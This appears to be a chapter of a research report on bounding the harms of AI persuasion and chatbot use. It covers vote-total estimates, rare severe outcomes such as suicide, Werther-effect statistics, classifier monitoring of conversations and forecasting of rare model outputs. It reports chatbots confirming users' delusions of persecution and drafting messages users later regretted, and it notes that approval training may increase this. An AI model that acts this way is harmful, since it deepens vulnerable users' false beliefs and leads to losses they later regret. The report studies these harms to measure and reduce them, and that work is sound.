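This weakens the case for one promising way to restrict AI systems. Limiting a model to short, slow messages reduced its effect on opinions, probably because it could make fewer factual claims. If information is not what gets people to act, such a limit may do much less to reduce signatures, donations or purchases. All eight strategies worked fairly well, so banning any one would not help much either. However, the actions in these studies were low-stakes, and a limit might work differently when a reader stands to lose a lot.

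A change in opinion can fade before election day, but a signature or bank transfer made during the conversation remains in place even if the persuasion wears off. For decisions that readers can take at once, a verifier should therefore use the immediate effect and not reduce it to account for forgetting.

### Totals for a population

Suppose that an AI system reaches 30% of a million voters some time before an election. It raises the share choosing a candidate by 2 pp among those it reaches, and 10% of the effect remains on election day. The candidate gains

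1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 600 votes.

If all of these votes come from a single opponent, the margin changes by 1,200, which would decide only a very close election. The estimate could be far off, though, because it multiplies three uncertain figures. The gain is 50 votes with 10% reach, a 1 pp effect and 5% retention, but 8,000 with 50% reach, a 4 pp effect and 40% retention.

A verifier can use the higher figures to bound the total. If each of the three figures has at most a 1% chance of being too low, the chance that the total exceeds 8,000 is at most 3%. This holds even if the three errors are related, for example because the people who are easiest to reach are also the easiest to persuade. However, the 4 pp and the 40% must refer to the people actually reached.

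Average effects are well suited to such totals because the sum of all individual effects is the number of readers times the average effect. The total can therefore be calculated without knowing any reader's potential outcomes. With two candidates and no change in turnout, the election result would be the same whether the 600 votes came from gaining 600 converts or from gaining 10,600 and driving 10,000 voters to the opponent. Random differences between readers also tend to average out in a large group. If individual effects had a standard deviation of 25 points on an opinion scale, the average over 300,000 independently drawn readers would have a standard deviation of less than 0.05 points.

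Uncertainty about the persuader does not shrink in this way. Suppose that persuaders' average effects on vote choice have a mean of 2 pp and a standard deviation τ of 1 pp. If 1,000 independent canvassers each talk to 300 of the voters, the strong canvassers offset the weak ones. The expected gain is still 600 votes, with a standard deviation of about 9. If a single AI model talks to all 300,000 voters, its effect is one draw from that distribution, and the standard deviation is 300 votes. The 99.9% bound is about 1,530 votes for the model and about 630 for the canvassers.

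Having several models helps only if their errors are independent. If the effects of n models have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

τ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Models from different companies may use similar training data and methods, so the correlation ρ is unlikely to be zero. With a correlation of only 0.2, even an unlimited number of models would leave 45% of the original spread. An update that makes one widely used model more persuasive affects all its conversations at once, and testing the old version on more participants would not have revealed the change.

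## Rare severe outcomes that persuasion experiments do not measure

An election forecast depends on the sum of all individual effects, so a few extreme reactions hardly change it. For many safety specifications, however, those reactions would be the main concern. After talking with a chatbot, a person might harm herself, become more delusional, attack somebody or give her savings to a fraudster. Researchers cannot predict such events from average opinion.

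### Why persuasion trials miss these events

Persuasion trials record opinions, or small acts such as signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus. Follow-up surveys mostly repeat the same questions. A participant who had a breakdown a week after the conversation would probably appear in the data only as someone who did not return for the follow-up.

The conversations are also short, and the researchers choose the subject. In the 2025 policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants had about seven exchanges with the AI. Dangerous conversations in everyday use can be much longer. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. In one group of severe cases, the AI confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence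 agencies were persecuting them. These conversations ran to 30, 50 or more exchanges, and the users' stories became more elaborate over time.

In such conversations the AI agrees with the user, whereas in persuasion trials it argues for an assigned position. Somebody who is already certain that her neighbours are spying on her would rate her certainty at 100 out of 100 both before and after the conversation. The measured effect would be zero, even if the conversation led her to confront them.

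The people most at risk may not take part in persuasion experiments. Researchers may screen them out for ethical reasons, and a person in acute crisis is unlikely to sign up for a paid survey about politics. On Claude.ai, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. If only vulnerable people were at risk and a trial recruited them at a tenth of their normal frequency, the trial would understate the risk by a factor of ten.

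### The rule of three

Suppose that researchers followed up n independent conversations and found that none had led to a severe event. If each conversation has probability p of leading to one, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For a 99.9% bound, the 3 becomes 6.9. If the researchers found one event instead of none, the 95% bound would be 4.7/n.

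The 2025 policy experiments had about 77,000 participants. If somebody had checked one conversation for each participant and found that none led to a severe event, the upper bound on the rate would be 3.9 in 100,000. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. At that rate, one conversation for each user would produce about 47,000 severe events. The true number could be zero, but the check would not have ruled out a number that high. Nobody made this check in the experiments, so they don't support even this weak bound.

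For suicide, the imaginary trial would add nothing to ordinary death statistics, which already give a lower ceiling. A chatbot cannot have caused more suicides among its users than occurred. If 1.2 billion users died by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the rate in many countries, there would be 120,000 such deaths a year. If a trial of 77,000 people recorded no suicides, the rule of three would still allow 2.4 million a year, assuming each user had one conversation a week.

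The rule also assumes that the check detects every event. If it detects only one in ten, the bound rises to 30/n. The rule further assumes that conversations are independent, but a vulnerable person is still vulnerable in her next conversation. If the risk depends mostly on the person, n should be the number of people rather than the number of conversations.

### Signs of harm in everyday use

Companies that run chatbots can examine far more conversations than any trial includes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of serious distress.

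| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal intent | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people fall into more than one category. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, and that small differences in measurement can greatly affect estimates of such rare conditions. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, a classifier that finds every such message but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest would flag about 11 messages in 10,000, ten of them wrongly. OpenAI accepts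 some false alarms because a stricter classifier would miss more real cases.

Sharma and colleagues looked for something closer to harm. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, or makes her value judgments or actions less consistent with her own values. Transcripts seldom show what a user values, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. The most common severe kind was reality distortion potential, in which the AI confirms a delusional belief or provides fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

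They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, often acting on it. In 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%), the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message drafted by the AI that they later regretted. The consequences included financial losses, damaged relationships and legal trouble. But a user who cancelled a subscription because of a false belief could also count, so these percentages are not rates of severe harm.

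Sharma and colleagues think both figures are probably too low, because a case counts only if the user reveals it in the same conversation. Most people who had adopted a distorted belief still held it and expressed no regret. The researchers found no verifiable case of a user replacing her own values with the AI's. With no such cases in 1.5 million conversations, the rule of three would put their rate below two in a million. That bound covers only cases visible in a transcript, and people may absorb someone else's moral judgments without noticing.

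The classifiers may often have confused moderate cases with severe ones. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so that figure leaves room for such errors. An initial filter also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

The two companies' percentages are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted users and messages while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. Suppose every user has ten conversations a week and 0.076% of conversations are severe. The share of users affected that week could be anywhere from 0.076%, if all ten of each affected user's conversations are severe, to 0.76%, if each has only one severe conversation.

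The risk also varies greatly with the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of all use. Finding no severe outcomes in debates about tax policy would therefore be weak evidence about conversations on a failing marriage. Users also rated the problematic conversations more positively than average, so training a model to win approval could make them more common. Their share of the conversations that users had rated rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the mix of users who give ratings may have changed.

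### Prevalence and causation

None of these figures measures how many people would have been better off without a chatbot. A user who writes about suicide may have had such thoughts for years. The conversation may worsen those thoughts, have no effect or persuade her to seek help. OpenAI notes that mental distress exists in every society, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will encounter it.

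Even with a count of severe events, we could not tell how many the chatbot caused or prevented. Suppose that 1,000 of the people who express suicidal intent in a given week later attempt suicide. The chatbot might have caused 300 of these attempts and prevented 300 others, or it might have had no effect on anybody. The count would be 1,000 either way, because opposite effects cancel out in a total as they do in an average.

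Some Claude.ai users blamed the AI for what they had done, which is better evidence of causation than signs of distress alone. But a person who regrets an angry message to her former partner might have written a similar one without the AI. Most users with distorted beliefs had also sought confirmation and built on it, and some might have found that confirmation elsewhere.

Lawsuits examine causation in individual cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. A court can study the complete chat record and hear from people who knew the user, which gives it far more detail than a survey. It still has to judge what would have happened without the chatbot, and a settlement would leave that question open. Lawsuits also cannot show how often chatbots cause or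 prevent deaths, because families can sue only if they discover the conversations, and nobody sues over a death that a chatbot prevented.

### News reports of suicide

Research on news reports offers the best evidence that text can have rare, severe effects. Suicides increase after the media report one, which is known as the "Werther effect". *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that compared the number of suicides before and after such reports, and found that suicides were 13% more frequent afterwards (a rate ratio of 1.13).

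| Reports | Outcome | Studies | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide of a celebrity | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) |
| Suicide of a celebrity, with the method | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) |
| Each additional report about suicide | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) |

The median study measured the increase in suicides after celebrity deaths over about four weeks. An earlier meta-analysis, which Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite, estimated 2.6 additional suicides per million people in the month after such reports (0.9 to 4.3). That would be 260 deaths in a country of 100 million, but only 0.2 expected deaths in a trial with 77,000 readers, so the trial would most likely record none. If it did record none, its upper bound would be 39 per million, 15 times the estimated effect.

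There are serious objections to concluding that the reports caused the additional suicides. Nobody randomly assigned the reports, and the studies compare totals for whole populations, so they don't show whether the people who died had read or watched any of them. Coverage of a celebrity's death appears at about the same time as the death itself, which makes it hard to separate the influence of the text from the shock of the loss. The studies also follow suicides for two months at most, so they can't show whether some of the deaths would have happened later anyway.

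Publication bias probably exaggerates the average as well. Studies with small effects appeared to be missing from the analysis of celebrity deaths (p = 0.01). Three of its 14 studies concerned the actor Robin Williams, and leaving out two of them lowered the rate ratio to 1.10. Separately, adding studies at serious risk of bias also gave 1.10. In an older review of 55 studies, only 36% of findings showed an increase, although the review counted increases without measuring their size.

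The larger rise in suicides by the reported method supports a causal effect, since a bad economy or a seasonal trend would not obviously increase that method more than others. Some of those people might have died anyway and copied the method, but total suicides rose too. Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, fitted a contagion model to US data and estimated large but temporary increases in the spread of suicidal thoughts and behaviour after Williams's death in 2014 and after two celebrity deaths in the same week of 2018. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers and concluded that the vast majority support a causal link. However, most of this research uses similar population data, so the papers could share biases. Some causal effect seems likely, but it may well be smaller than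 13%.

The studies of celebrity deaths also differed by more than chance would explain. The effect of the next death matters more for an upper bound than the average effect. The reported variance between studies is 0.00 on the logarithmic scale, but this is a rounded figure, and the unrounded value could be almost 0.005. With that value, the upper end of the 95% prediction interval for the next celebrity death would be a rate ratio of about 1.3.

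General reports about suicide had no detectable effect per article, but a large volume of them could still do harm. At the upper end of the interval, each additional article would multiply the rate by 1.008, so 20 would multiply it by about 1.17. The average may also combine harmful reports with helpful ones. Stories about people who overcome a crisis seem to reduce suicides, which researchers call the Papageno effect. In a newsletter on psychiatric research, Gratzer cites a study that linked public attention to a song about a person who survives a crisis by calling a helpline with 245 fewer suicides in the United States. Gratzer also describes a 2026 study of suicide rates in Tennessee and 19 other states after the singer Jon Bon Jovi helped to stop a suicide attempt in 2024. The researchers claim it is the first evidence of a Papageno effect from a widely publicised true story of survival.

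If the wording of news reports about suicide affects how many people die by suicide, changing it should save lives. Many countries have guidelines that ask journalists to leave out the method and avoid sensational language. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries. After the guidelines appeared, media items were 33% more likely to follow the advice on methods. But only three studies measured suicides, too few for a firm conclusion.

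Chatbot developers have the same gap in their evidence. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared the updated model's answers with GPT-4o's on difficult cases found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. These figures measure changes in the model's responses, not whether fewer users came to harm.

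The 13% figure does not apply directly to chatbots. A news report gives millions of people the same words about somebody they admire, while a chatbot writes privately to one person, who may have told it about her distress. The chatbot can point her to help or reinforce her despair.

### Forecasting rare outputs

A developer can learn more about rare outputs than about rare reactions, because it can give a model the same query thousands of times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use repeated queries to predict failures that a small test would miss, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a specified behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query that the model refuses 1,000 times in a row may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

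They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory describes the largest values in big samples. It implies that for many distributions of scores, the far end follows a simple pattern:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in a test and extend the line to rarer queries. When the line fits, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor, which is less than one. If the worst of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000, that factor is two thirds. The forecast then continues as follows.

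| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

Small probabilities also add up across queries, so the behaviour can be likely to appear at least once even when each query rarely produces it.

In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also forecast how often a query would exceed a given elicitation probability that no test query had exceeded, and were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores was typically wrong by a factor of more than 2,000, so a curve that fits ordinary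 cases can describe extreme ones very badly.

The forecasts are estimates, not upper bounds. Across all tests of the worst query, they were too low 34% of the time. A bound that is too low only 5% of the time would require adding a margin to the forecast, and Jones and colleagues leave such estimates of uncertainty to later work. They tested deployments at most about a thousand times as large as the evaluation. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is false if people adapt their requests to the model.

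A developer could apply the method to outputs that confirm a delusion or encourage self-harm. The forecast would then cover one part of the risk:

P(severe event) ≤ P(listed output) + P(severe event without a listed output)

The first term assumes that every reader of a listed output comes to serious harm, so it is a safe but loose upper bound. At Claude.ai's rate of severe reality distortion potential, it would be 76 in 100,000, about 20 times the bound from the imaginary clean trial. Better safeguards could lower it. The second term covers people who react badly to text that looked harmless, and no test of outputs can bound it.

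Researchers also cannot apply the same extrapolation directly to readers. Jones and colleagues can measure a one-in-a-million probability for a single query because the model starts afresh every time. A reader cannot return to her earlier state, and there is no continuous score to extrapolate from because she either comes to harm or does not. Researchers could instead study the highest scores on a questionnaire about paranoia or suicidal thoughts, but they would need evidence that a forecast of extreme scores also predicts extreme events.

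### Monitoring and trials that would tighten the bound

To improve monitoring, reviewers could start by reading a random sample of the conversations that classifiers do not flag, with privacy protections, to estimate how many severe cases the classifiers miss. If 3,000 such conversations contained no severe case, the 95% upper bound on the rate would still be about one in 1,000 by the rule of three, which is higher than the rate Sharma and colleagues detected. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 conversations with no severe case. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, which could warn a developer before the first harmful output appears.

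Measuring what happens to readers requires information from outside the chat. With users' consent, researchers could link accounts to hospital and death records and count severe events per person per year. They could also compare the earlier chatbot use of people admitted in a psychiatric emergency with that of similar people who were not. This needs far fewer participants because it starts with the rare cases. But distressed people may use chatbots more, so a difference in use would not establish that chatbots caused the emergencies.

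A randomised trial could measure how chatbots affect users' health. Giving vulnerable people a chatbot that researchers believe to be dangerous would be unethical, but a developer could introduce a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and compare their later health with that of other users. This would measure the difference between two versions of the system. Paying a random group to stop using chatbots for several months would come closer to measuring the total effect of chatbot use, although the most dependent users would be the least likely to agree.

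If the suicide rate is 10 per 100,000 a year, such trials would need about 10 million people in each group, followed for a year, to detect a 13% increase with 80% probability. Even if both groups had the same number of suicides, the 95% upper bound on the increase would be about 7 per million people a year, or almost 9,000 suicides among 1.2 billion users. Detecting a 13% increase in a broader outcome that affects 1% of people a year, such as emergency treatment for a mental health crisis, would take about 100,000 people per group. Developers already have that many users, but they would need health records and the users' consent. The model would also have to stay the same for the whole year, or the result would apply to a mixture of versions.
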